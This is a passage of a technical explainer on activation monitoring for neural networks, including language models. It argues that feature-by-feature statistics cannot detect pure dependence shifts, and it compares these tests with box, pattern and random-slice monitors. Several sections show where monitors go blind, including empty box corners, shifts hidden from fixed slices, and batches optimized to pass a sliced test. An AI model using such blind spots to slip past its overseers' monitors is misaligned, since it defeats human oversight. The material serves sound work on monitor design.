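# Why marginal statistics can miss coordinated shifts in activation monitoring

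## What an activation monitor compares, and what counts as a coordinated shift

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every input or, in a language model, for every token (a word or a piece of one). An activation monitor is a program that reads these vectors while the network runs and raises an alarm when they stop looking normal.

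Developers already run monitors of this general kind on large commercial models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's version, which feeds the activation vector of every token at one layer in the middle of the model to a probe (a small classifier, often linear, trained on such vectors) and compares the probe's score with a threshold. The model computes the vectors anyway, so the probe is the only extra computation. The best probes in the paper did about as well as classifiers built on full language models, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token a model samples and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive automated investigators.

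A probe is built from examples of what it should detect, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. A monitor can also work without examples of trouble, by comparing new activations with a record of normal ones. What it can detect then depends on how it makes the comparison, which it usually does one feature at a time. A feature is one coordinate of whatever the monitor reads. It can be a single neuron, one dimension of the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its result), or one unit of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list, mostly zeros, whose entries people can often interpret).

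### One input, or a whole batch

The reference sample contains activation vectors that engineers collected while they trusted the model, and it serves as the record of normal behaviour. The current sample contains the newer vectors.

Some monitors score one input at a time, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a hypothesis test on a sample of one. The detector computes a number from an input x and compares it with a threshold to decide whether x came from the reference distribution.

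Other monitors take a batch of vectors and test whether the distribution that produced them has drifted. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) tests P_R = P_C against P_R ≠ P_C, where P_R is the distribution behind the reference sample and P_C is the one behind the current sample. Its data come from an online shop, but the same statistics apply to activations. For a deployed network, *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) compares a reference window of inputs from nominal conditions with a window of the most recent inputs, after the network's own feature extractor has turned both into vectors.

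A monitor that is good at detecting abnormal inputs isn't necessarily good at detecting a change in the mix of inputs, or the reverse. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) studies a classifier that finds diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. If its maker validates it on patients from many hospitals, but most of its use then comes from a district where one ethnic group predominates, an outlier detector misses the change because every new photograph resembles some photograph in the validation set. The change matters because the classifier's sensitivity in the paper's data ranged from 0.50 for one ethnic group to 0.79 for another. Conversely, *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) points out that its batch tests cannot determine whether any particular input is abnormal.

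A language model's activations can drift without an attack. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the residual streams of two open models, froze the probes, and then updated the models. About 2 percent of the probes got markedly worse after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, compared with 43 to 54 percent after fine-tuning, depending on the method. Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still there but had moved. A batch test on activations should detect such a shift, but whether it does depends on which parts of the distribution it compares.

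### What the marginals leave out

A feature's marginal distribution is the distribution of its values taken alone, which a histogram can show. The joint distribution covers all the features together, including how they depend on one another. The marginals can be calculated from the joint distribution, but not the other way around. A theorem that Abe Sklar published in 1959 shows that the missing information is exactly the dependence between the features.

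Write F(x₁, …, xₙ) for the probability that every feature is at or below its given value, and F₁, …, Fₙ for the same probabilities feature by feature. Sklar's theorem guarantees a function C, the copula, with

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)).

The copula, C, is the joint distribution of the features' percentiles, with each percentile taken within that feature's own marginal. For continuous features, converting values to percentiles flattens every histogram. This removes the shape of each marginal and keeps only how the features vary together, such as whether a high percentile in one tends to come with a high or a low percentile in another. *Sklar's Theorem and Quantum State Reconstruction from All-Context Dependence* (2026) summarizes this as "joint distribution = marginals + copula" and notes that stretching or rescaling features one by one does not change the copula if it preserves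 the order of each feature's values.

The converse of the theorem also holds, so any set of marginals can be combined with any copula to give a valid joint distribution. Even when a monitor finds that every marginal matches its reference exactly, the dependence between activations is still unconstrained.

Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, argues that a joint distribution separates cleanly into marginals and dependence only when every variable is continuous. A sparse-autoencoder unit that is exactly zero on 95 percent of tokens is not continuous, because its percentiles jump straight to 0.95, and the data do not determine the copula below that point. Different joint distributions can still have identical marginals. For example, two units that each fire on 5 percent of tokens might always fire together or never do so, with the same firing rates either way.

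The standard example uses two features. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, but their correlation is +0.8 in the reference sample and −0.8 in the current one. The two features used to share a sign on about 80 percent of inputs, and now they share it on about 20 percent, yet their individual histograms haven't changed. Pullu and colleagues describe tests that look at one feature at a time as "strictly blind" to changes of this sort. This is literally true, because more vectors would only give more precise estimates of the same two bell curves.

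Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, define drift as any change in the distribution that generates the data, so the flip counts as drift. They also remark that, without a machine's help, people can hardly observe a change in correlation alone. This seems right for 4,096 features, which would need more than eight million pairwise scatter plots, but too pessimistic for two features, which need only one.

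However, the flip raises the variance of the difference between the two features from 0.4 to 3.6. This difference is a slice, meaning a one-dimensional view along a direction that mixes features, in this case the diagonal. A view along either axis is just one of the two histograms, which don't show the flip.

### Three coordinated shifts

A coordinated shift is a change that is small or absent in each feature alone but large when the features are taken together. This definition covers three different situations.

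In a spread-out mean shift, every feature's average moves a little. Each movement is too small to stand out from that feature's noise, but the movements add up across thousands of features. Because the marginals change, a feature-by-feature check can detect the shift, but the signal in each feature is weak. More data makes it easier to detect.

In a pure dependence shift, the copula changes but the marginals do not, as when the correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8. A feature-by-feature check cannot detect such a shift with any amount of data.

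An odd combination is a matter for single-input scoring, and the distribution need not have changed at all. Go back to the reference sample with correlation +0.8, and take one input whose two features have the values 2 and −2. About one input in 22 lies that far out on any given feature, so neither value is remarkable. But these features normally rise and fall together, and here they are 4 apart, when the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.63. That is a deviation of more than six standard deviations. In the reference distribution, the point (2, −2) is some 50 million times less likely than (2, 2), whose individual values are exactly as extreme. (Likelihood here means probability density. The usual tool for such cases is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean in units that account for the correlations.)

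### Two examples with 4,096 features

Two invented cases quantify the batch problem. Both start from the same reference distribution of 4,096 independent Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Several open models with seven or eight billion parameters have a residual stream of this width. The independence and Gaussian assumptions are unrealistic, but they make exact calculation possible.

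- Example A: every feature's mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations. The variances stay at 1 and the features stay independent.
- Example B: every pair of features acquires a correlation of 0.001. Each feature on its own keeps exactly the distribution it had.

Example A is a mean shift spread across many features, and Example B is a pure dependence shift. Both changes look negligible when features are examined one or two at a time. In Example A, a feature's old and new bell curves would be indistinguishable on a plot. In Example B, one feature explains a millionth of the variance of any other. Whether a monitor can detect either change depends on how many vectors it has and what it computes from them.

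### How to measure a monitor

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test raises an alarm when nothing has shifted. Engineers normally fix it in advance, often at 5 percent. Power is the probability of an alarm when a shift has occurred. It depends on the test, the shift and the sample size, so a claim that a test "detects drift" means little unless it specifies the kind of drift and the sample size. In the retinal study, Koch and colleagues tried a test that trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. For a shift in image quality, its power was 14 percent with 10 test images, 81 percent with 100 and 100 percent with 500. For a shift in the patients' sex, the same test with the same amount of training data had a power of only 4 percent with 500 test images, about what a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce with no shift. Raising that to 79 percent took 30,000 training images.

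AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual summary of performance for detectors that score single inputs. It is the probability that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. In Example A, using a single feature as the score to distinguish new vectors from old ones gives an AUROC of 0.506.

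AUROC contains no threshold, and an alarm needs one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how much can go wrong in between. Gao monitored an AI agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and gave the agent ten attempts at each case. A monitor built on mean activations reached an AUROC of 0.92. With its threshold set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. (Gao had set 40 such cases as the minimum for a firm conclusion, so the result is officially under-supported, but zero out of 38 is hard to wave away.)

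False alarms also accumulate. Gao calculates that a 5 percent false alarm rate per check becomes a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks. A monitor that tests each of several thousand features separately has the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Why engineers check one feature at a time anyway

The most obvious reason to test each feature separately is that it takes less computation. According to Pullu and colleagues, a per-feature test makes one pass down each column, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of rows, while an exact joint test that compares every row with every other grows with the square of that number. They ran the joint test on 3,000 rows at a time, from a table of 137.5 million. Per-feature results are also easy to read, such as a higher mean or a wider histogram, and they identify which feature changed. *What Does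 an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracks each sparse-autoencoder unit's mean activation and firing rate through training, then looks up the tokens on which the unit fires most strongly to see whether it responds to formatting, such as line breaks, or to the content of the problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tests each feature separately for growth in mean activation and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests. A joint test often returns one number for the whole vector, so an engineer still has to find out what changed after an alarm. Per-feature tests have also performed well. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) credits Rabanser and colleagues with state-of-the-art results on two image datasets from running a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two samples of a single variable, separately on each output of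 a classifier.

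## Checking one feature at a time

### The standard test, step by step

The usual feature-by-feature batch test, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as a simple baseline, starts with two lists of values for one feature, one from the reference sample and one from the current sample. For every number z, it computes the fraction of each list that lies at or below z. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between those two fractions:

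Z = max over z of |F_R(z) − F_C(z)|.

A Z of 0 means the two lists have identical distributions, and a Z of 1 means they don't overlap at all. The test then converts Z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both lists came from the same distribution. This conversion works for any continuous distribution, which is useful because activations rarely follow a bell curve.

The monitor repeats this for all K features and raises an alarm if the smallest p-value is below α/K, where α is the false-alarm rate the engineers will accept. Dividing by K is called the Bonferroni correction. For 4,096 features and α = 5 percent, the threshold is about 0.000012. Without the correction, the threshold would be 0.05, and chance alone would put the p-values of about 205 features below it.

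Rabanser and colleagues chose this correction because it is valid however the tests depend on one another. Less conservative alternatives typically need assumptions about that dependence. Activation features are often correlated, so the choice makes sense here too.

The correction also reduces sensitivity less than that tiny threshold suggests. With 1,000 vectors in each sample, a single test at 5 percent raises an alarm when the gap reaches about 0.061, and a test corrected for 4,096 features does so at about 0.110. The required gap is 1.8 times as large, so detecting the same gap in one feature takes roughly three times as many vectors.

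The test can find real surprises. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that the official training and test sets differ. For images of the digit 6, the smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. (The difference is harmless, but nobody had planted it.)

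Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a 14-column census table with no drift and reports that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms. The evidence is weaker than the text suggests, because the paper's tables list identical counts with and without the correction. Fourteen independent tests at 5 percent each would raise an alarm on about half of all days, yet the supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so on fewer than one day in 30. My best guess is that the software corrected both runs, but I can't confirm this from the paper.

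Singh also gives the corrected threshold as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The paper's result on the population stability index is more useful. This index compares histograms, using the same cutoff for every sample size. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 rows a day, and on 1.6 days with 200 rows a day.

### Why more data cannot help

Suppose that the joint distribution changes but every marginal stays the same. The p-value for feature k, written p_k, depends only on that feature's two lists, and both lists come from the same distribution. So the probability that p_k falls at or below any level t is at most t, which is the defining property of a valid p-value. The monitor raises an alarm if at least one p_k is at or below α/K. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

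Pr(alarm) ≤ Pr(p₁ ≤ α/K) + … + Pr(p_K ≤ α/K) ≤ K × α/K = α.

The sample size appears nowhere in this argument, and neither does the dependence between features. The monitor's power against a pure dependence shift is therefore no higher than the false-alarm rate, with a hundred vectors or a hundred billion. (The argument does assume that the vectors within each sample are independent draws. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not, which can cause extra false alarms but doesn't help to detect the shift.)

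The alarm rate can even fall when features start to move together. With 4,096 independent features, it is about 4.9 percent. If all the features became copies of one another, the monitor would in effect run a single test at the corrected threshold, and the rate would drop to about 0.001 percent.

Hinder and colleagues prove in their survey that drift is equivalent to statistical dependence between the data and the time of collection. A feature-by-feature monitor checks only whether each feature separately is independent of time. For example, two units might each fire on half of all inputs, always together before an update and never together after it. Neither unit alone would then help determine whether an input arrived before or after the update, but the pair would always be enough to tell.

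Example B meets the proof's conditions exactly, so the test's power never exceeds 5 percent, even though the pairwise correlations of 0.001 raise the variance of the features' average fivefold.

Which shifts per-feature tests miss depends on the choice of coordinates. Rabanser and colleagues also ran their per-feature tests on principal components, the directions in which the reference data vary most. For the pair of features whose correlation flips from +0.8 to −0.8, the first principal component is the diagonal, and the variance along it falls from 1.8 to 0.2. That produces a Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap of 0.24, which a test with 200 vectors per sample would almost always detect. But the new coordinates have their own marginals and copula, so testing them one at a time will miss some other dependence shift. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that when a method compresses its data before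 testing, it is "trivial to construct pathological cases" in which the data shift and the compressed version doesn't. They speculate that such cases are very unlikely unless someone is trying to cause them.

### A small shift in every feature

A feature-by-feature test will eventually detect the shift in Example A, where every mean moves by 0.02 standard deviations. How long that takes depends on how the monitor combines the evidence.

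To keep the calculation simple, suppose the engineers know the reference means and variances exactly and test each feature's mean instead of using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. They collect n current vectors, average each feature, and multiply by √n. The result for feature k, z_k, has a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 without the shift and 0.02√n with it. The engineers want a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent.

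**The smallest p-value.** A feature could move up or down, so the test is two-sided, and the Bonferroni threshold corresponds to |z_k| > 4.37. All 4,096 features have the same chance q of crossing it, and the monitor needs only one to do so:

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰⁹⁶ = 0.8, which gives q ≈ 0.00039.

A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.36 standard deviations with that probability. So 0.02√n must be at least 4.37 − 3.36 ≈ 1.02, which requires an n of about 2,600.

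At that sample size, only 1.6 features are expected to exceed the threshold. An engineer investigating the alarm would find one or two features that seemed to have moved, although all 4,096 had.

**The sum of squares.** The monitor can instead add up all the z_k². Without a shift, the total has mean 4,096 and standard deviation √(2 × 4,096) ≈ 90.5. The shift raises the mean by λ = 4,096 × n × 0.02² ≈ 1.64n and the variance by 4λ. For 5 percent false alarms and 80 percent power,

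λ ≈ 1.645 × 90.5 + 0.842 × √(8,192 + 4λ).

The solution is λ ≈ 229, so n is about 140.

If the engineers knew in advance that every feature would rise by the same amount, they could add up the feature values. Dividing each vector's sum by √4,096 = 64 gives a quantity with standard deviation 1, and the shift raises its mean by 64 × 0.02 = 1.28. Because the sign of the shift is also known, a one-sided test is enough, and it needs n = (1.645 + 0.842)²/1.28² ≈ 3.8, or 4 vectors.

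Now suppose one feature moves by 1.28 standard deviations and the others don't change. The old and new mean vectors are the same distance apart as in Example A, but the ranking of the first two tests reverses.

| Test | Vectors needed if all 4,096 features move by 0.02 | Vectors needed if one feature moves by 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value, with Bonferroni | 2,600 | 17 |
| Sum of squares | 140 | 140 |
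| Known direction | 4 | 4 |

If the reference sample is no larger than the current one, its noise roughly doubles all of these numbers. Correlation between features can increase them much more. If every pair of features had a correlation of 0.01 both before and after the shift, the noise in their sum would grow so much that the known-direction test would need about 160 vectors instead of 4.

Rabanser and colleagues found the same slow improvement on real images. Across all the shifts they simulated on two image collections, separate tests on the raw pixels detected 3 percent of shifts with 10 images, 36 percent with 100, 54 percent with 1,000 and 72 percent with 10,000.

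### Few features or many

The smallest p-value is a good statistic when a few features move a lot, because it leaves out the noise in all the others. The sum of squares includes that noise, but it also adds up evidence too weak to notice in any one feature. If the total shift is fixed at 1.28 and split equally among m features, the two tests need the same number of vectors when m is about 30.

In *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011) worked out the general rule for regression models, which include this problem as a simple case. The sum of squares is close to optimal when at least about √K of the K features move, and the smallest p-value is optimal when no more than about the fourth root of K do. With 4,096 features, those boundaries are 64 and 8, and between them both tests are suboptimal and can be powerless. The theorems apply as K grows without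 limit, so these numbers are only rough guides for a real monitor.

A method called higher criticism covers the middle range. The statistician John Tukey introduced it in 1976 with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is proud to find 11 of them significant at the 5 percent level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the count itself:

HC = √N × (fraction significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95),

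where N is the number of tests. A value of 2 or more suggests that something real is present. The young researcher's score is −0.43.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, extended the idea by computing the score at every significance level up to some limit, such as 50 percent, and taking the largest score. They proved that when the tests are independent and a small fraction of features shift by the same amount, this method detects the change whenever any test could, without knowing how many features moved or how far. When more than about the fourth root of N features move, Bonferroni and the usual procedure for controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of false positives among the flagged features) fail to detect some of these shifts.

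A simulation in Donoho and Jin's later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2015), shows where the extra power comes from. Out of a million test statistics, 1,000 have a mean of 2 instead of 0. None of these needs to stand out, because noise alone produces values near 5. Yet over 100 repetitions, the scores with and without the shift were well separated. The shift is easier to detect by counting values above 4 than values above 2. Noise produces about 22,750 values above 2 and the shift adds about 480, an excess of 3.2 standard deviations. Above 4, noise produces only about 32 values and the shift adds 23, an excess of 4 standard deviations.

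The score is easy for a monitor to compute by sorting the p-values and scanning the list once, but setting the threshold takes more care. Donoho and Jin recommend a variant that ignores p-values below 1/N, because the smallest ones make the score erratic. With 5,000 independent tests, the simulated threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is 3.22. Activation features are not independent, so engineers would have to set their own threshold, for example by repeatedly shuffling whole vectors between the two samples and recomputing the score.

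In Example A, where every feature moves, higher criticism would need roughly 250 vectors, which is more than the sum of squares needs but a tenth as many as Bonferroni. Its advantage over Bonferroni, which uses only the smallest p-value, shrinks if the features move by very different amounts, because the largest shifts can then be detected on their own.

Higher criticism and the sum of squares don't solve Example B, because they combine evidence about individual features and no individual feature provides any. The union-bound proof doesn't cover these methods, because their alarm rates can change somewhat when the dependence between features changes. But in Example B the joint distribution of the z_k doesn't depend on the sample size, so collecting more vectors still doesn't help.

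### Boxes around single inputs

Monitors that score one input at a time can also treat each feature separately. The simplest kind records the minimum and maximum of every neuron over the training data and warns when a new input pushes any neuron outside its range. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) defines this monitor and several refinements. The ranges form a box, and the monitor accepts any input whose activations fall inside it. The box takes only two numbers per neuron to store and two comparisons per neuron to check. Every warning is easy to justify, since it means a neuron took a value that it never took on the training data.

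The weakness is that most of the box may contain no reference vectors. In the earlier example, two features have a correlation of +0.8. Each feature would range from about −3.9 to 3.9 in a reference sample of 10,000 vectors, so the box monitor accepts that example's point (2, −2). It would also accept (3.5, −3.5).

The problem grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the normal activations fill a ball of radius 1. The smallest box around it has sides of length 2. In two dimensions, the ball fills 79 percent of the box. In ten dimensions, the ball's volume is π⁵/120 ≈ 2.55 and the box's is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the ball fills about 0.25 percent. The other 99.75 percent of the box consists of combinations that never occur in normal operation, and the monitor accepts all of them.

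Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, examined these empty corners in two image classifiers. A box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. Their digit classifier had 40 monitored neurons, so its box had about a trillion corners, and the 60,000 training images in MNIST can occupy at most 60,000 of them. The researchers sampled points from 1,000 unoccupied corners and fed them into the remaining layers of the network, which often classified them with high confidence even though no training image had produced similar activations.

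It is less clear how often a real input would land in such a corner. Cheng and colleagues altered images until their activations reached a corner, and in one case the network then classified a 1 as a 4. But when they defined the corners narrowly, they often had trouble finding such images and could not tell whether any existed. The monitor offers no protection in an empty corner, which matters most if someone is looking for one.

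A box can also be too tight at its faces. If a new vector comes from the same distribution as N reference vectors, the chance that a given continuous feature sets a new minimum or maximum is 2/(N + 1). With 10,000 reference vectors and 4,096 independent features, the expected number of new records is 0.82 per vector, and the monitor would raise a false alarm on 56 percent of normal inputs. Getting that down to 1 percent would take about 815,000 reference vectors or wider ranges, and wider ranges add still more empty space. (Correlated features would tend to set their records together, so the real rate would probably be lower.)

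### Remembering combinations

One repair is to use several small boxes instead of one large one. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, group the training vectors into clusters and then draw a box around each cluster. To measure how much empty space this removes, they divide the original box into a grid of cells and count the cells that the small boxes touch. In their worked example with five points in two dimensions, two small boxes cover 7 of the 25 cells, or 28 percent. They also build "bad" boxes from inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls in both a "good" and a "bad" box, the monitor reports the result as uncertain. Each small box still ignores the dependence between features inside it, but the small boxes leave less room for odd combinations.

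In the 2022 work on corners, Cheng and colleagues repaired the network instead. They retrained only the layers after the monitored one, so that the network would give every digit a probability of about 10 percent for points from empty corners. The monitor remained valid because the layers that feed it hadn't changed. Accuracy on the test images went from 98.8 to 98.84 percent. The box still accepts the odd combination, but the network no longer classifies it with high confidence.

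Pattern monitors instead store combinations directly. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) reduced each neuron to one bit, on or off. For each class, they recorded every pattern produced by correctly classified training images. A new input triggers a warning if its pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than γ neurons. This monitor can detect a pure dependence change that a box cannot, such as when two neurons that always fired together start to fire separately.

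This caused false alarms in the early versions. On a traffic-sign classifier, a monitor covering only stop signs and a quarter of the 84 neurons in one layer flagged 32.92 percent of ordinary validation images when it required exact matches (γ = 0). Allowing three mismatches reduced that to 4.58 percent. On MNIST, allowing two mismatches cut the rate from 7.66 to 0.6 percent.

The tolerance also lets more errors through. With exact matching, the network had misclassified 10.7 percent of the flagged MNIST images. Since it misclassified 1.19 percent of all images, the monitor caught about 69 percent of the network's mistakes. With two mismatches allowed, the share of flagged images that were misclassified rose to 31.66 percent, but the monitor caught only about 16 percent of the network's mistakes.

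One bit per neuron is also very coarse. For the two features with correlation +0.8, the point (2, −2) has the pattern "on, off", which about 10 percent of normal inputs share, so the monitor accepts it. Cheng's 2020 paper allows several bits per neuron to record which interval each value falls in. With cutoffs at −1, 0 and 1, the point becomes "highest, lowest", which fewer than one in 10,000 normal inputs would produce. But two bits per neuron allow 4^d patterns instead of 2^d, so any reference sample will contain a smaller share of them and more normal inputs will look new.

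To reduce the false alarms, Cheng calculated how far small disturbances to each training input could move each neuron, and stored every pattern within those bounds. The monitor then provably never warns about an input that differs from a training example only by such a disturbance. In a laboratory test with a network that used a camera to steer around a track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent, while the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions such as darkness or ice about as often as before. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

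All these results come from small image networks, and the methods don't transfer easily to a language model. The 2018 monitor stores its patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact way to represent a large set of bit strings. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit for these diagrams at about 200 variables. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would need about twenty times that many, even at one bit per dimension.

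## Random slices and the sliced Wasserstein distance

When the correlation between the two features flips from +0.8 to −0.8, the diagonal slice changes but neither histogram does. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which direction will matter. A common solution, which Pullu and colleagues included in their benchmark, is to draw directions at random, compare the two samples along each one, and average the results.

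### Sorting and averaging

The comparison along one direction often uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one list have to move to turn it into the other. In one dimension, this only takes sorting. Pair the smallest value in one list with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on:

Wₚᵖ = (1/n) × sum over i of |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|ᵖ,

where x₍ᵢ₎ and y₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th smallest values. The lists (8, 1, 3) and (2, 9, 3) pair up as 1 with 2, 3 with 3, and 8 with 9, so W₁ is 2/3. The version with p = 2 is convenient for calculations, because for two bell curves W₂² is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations.

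Vectors with many features have no such ordering. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, note that standard methods for computing the full distance take time that grows at least as fast as n³. The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids this by averaging over slices:

SW₂² = the average, over all directions θ of length 1, of W₂² between the two samples' slices along θ.

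A program estimates the average by Monte Carlo, using L random directions. Each direction is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers (one per feature), divided by its length. The program projects every activation vector onto each direction, sorts each sample's projections to compute the squared distance between the samples, and averages the L squared distances. With 4,096 features, 1,000 directions and 100,000 vectors, projecting one sample takes about 410 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

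For the pair whose correlation flips, the distance along each feature is exactly 0, but the sliced distance is about 0.61 because the distribution changes along every slice except the two axes.

### All the slices together

Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions with the same slice along every direction are identical. A pure dependence shift therefore always changes at least one slice.

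The proof uses the distribution's characteristic function, which assigns to each vector ξ the average of exp(iξ·x) over the distribution and determines the distribution completely. The slice along θ determines this function at every multiple of θ. Every vector is a multiple of some direction, so the slices together determine the whole function, and therefore the distribution.

For example, suppose three features are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. In the reference sample they are independent. In the current sample the first two are still independent, but the third is always their product. Each feature is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, and each pair is still independent because all four combinations of its values are equally likely. The covariance matrix, which lists every feature's variance and every pair's covariance, is therefore unchanged.

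The sum of the three features does change:

| Sum | Probability if independent | Probability if the third is the product |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Both versions of the sum have mean 0 and variance 3, so they differ in shape. For a slice with weights a, b and c, the average cube of the projection goes from 0 to 6abc. The distribution of the projection changes exactly when all three weights are nonzero.

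*Application of the Cramér–Wold theorem to testing for invariance under group actions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2021) describes a sharper version of the theorem. If two distributions differ and the high moments of one of them do not grow too fast, a single randomly drawn direction will in principle separate them with probability 1. Activations always meet the moment condition because computers store them in number formats that have a largest value.

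However, the theorem doesn't limit how small the difference along that direction can be. If the three coins are mixed in with 4,096 independent features of variance 1, a random direction gives each coin a weight of about 1/64. The average cube of the projection then moves by about 6/64³, or 0.00002. That change would exceed the sampling noise in one slice only with more than ten billion vectors.

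### Finitely many slices

Even with unlimited data, a fixed set of slices leaves most of the joint distribution undetermined. Write Σ for the covariance matrix. The variance of the slice along θ is

θᵀΣθ = sum over all i and j of θᵢθⱼΣᵢⱼ.

The direction θ of each slice is known, so the slice's variance gives one linear equation in the unknown entries of the covariance matrix Σ. For d features, Σ is symmetric and has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. With 4,096 features, determining Σ takes 8,390,656 independent equations, and 1,000 slices give at most 1,000 of them.

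In *A Cramér–Wold theorem for elliptical distributions* (2022), Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford prove that this count is exact for elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussians. A suitable set of d(d + 1)/2 directions is enough to tell any two of them apart. With one direction fewer, every non-degenerate elliptical distribution has a different one that matches it on every slice. With two features, the count is three. The two axes miss the correlation flip, but adding the diagonal reveals it. For any d, one set that works is each feature on its own and the sum of each pair. Instead of checking all these directions, the monitor could compute the covariance matrix.

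Outside such families, no finite set of directions is enough, because for any such set there is a Gaussian and a non-Gaussian distribution with the same projections onto every direction in it. *A Cramér–Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) shows that a finite set can still distinguish mixtures of Gaussians. The number of directions required depends on the number of Gaussians and the dimension.

This is consistent with the result that one random direction is enough, because that result assumes the shift is fixed before the direction is drawn. The direction will then almost surely reveal the shift, given enough data. If the directions are fixed first, some shift will be invisible along all of them. Ordinary drift isn't chosen to avoid a monitor's directions, so the main problem with random slices is that drift changes each one so little.

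*LeJEPA* (2025) makes a more favorable case for using few slices. Its method trains image encoders by pushing random slices of their features towards a standard bell curve, with 256 slices by default. The paper argues that when a distribution is smooth, matching some slices constrains the ones in between. The method also redraws the directions at every training step, and the paper reports that as few as 16 redrawn directions can outperform thousands of fixed ones.

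The smoothness argument is weak for a monitor with thousands of features. The paper's error bound shrinks as M^(−2α/(d−1)), where M is the number of slices and α measures smoothness, roughly as the number of derivatives. Ignoring the constant, going from 1 slice to 1,000 in 4,096 dimensions halves the bound only if α is about 205. A sparse-autoencoder unit that is exactly zero on most tokens has a spike in its distribution, so it isn't smooth. Monitors should still redraw the directions to avoid a permanent blind spot, but doing so does not make the change along a typical direction larger.

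Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested LeJEPA's sliced criterion on batches of 256 vectors with 64 features. They confined each batch to a 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted the vectors to make the criterion as small as possible. The sliced test accepted every batch as a sample from a full 64-dimensional Gaussian. When they allowed only 32 dimensions, it still accepted 90 percent. This is a harsh test, since ordinary drift doesn't optimize against the monitor. But the batches were missing a quarter or half of their dimensions, which the covariance matrix would have shown.

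### Why random slices look alike

In high dimensions, most slices of most distributions are close to a bell curve. A random slice is a weighted sum of thousands of features, none with much weight, so something like the central limit theorem applies. Nadjahi and colleagues trace this line of work to papers by Vladimir Sudakov in 1978 and by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in 1984. Meckes proved a quantitative version of Diaconis and Freedman's result in *Approximation of projections of random vectors* (2009).

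Nadjahi and colleagues turned this into a formula for the sliced distance. Each step is simple:

1. Separate the means. If the mean vector moves by Δ, a slice's mean moves by θ·Δ, and the average of (θ·Δ)² over random directions is exactly |Δ|²/d.
2. Center both samples and replace each slice by a bell curve. If V is the total variance (the sum of all the features' variances), the average slice has variance V/d. Treat every slice as if it had this variance.
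3. Apply the formula for two bell curves, which leaves only the difference of the standard deviations.

The result is

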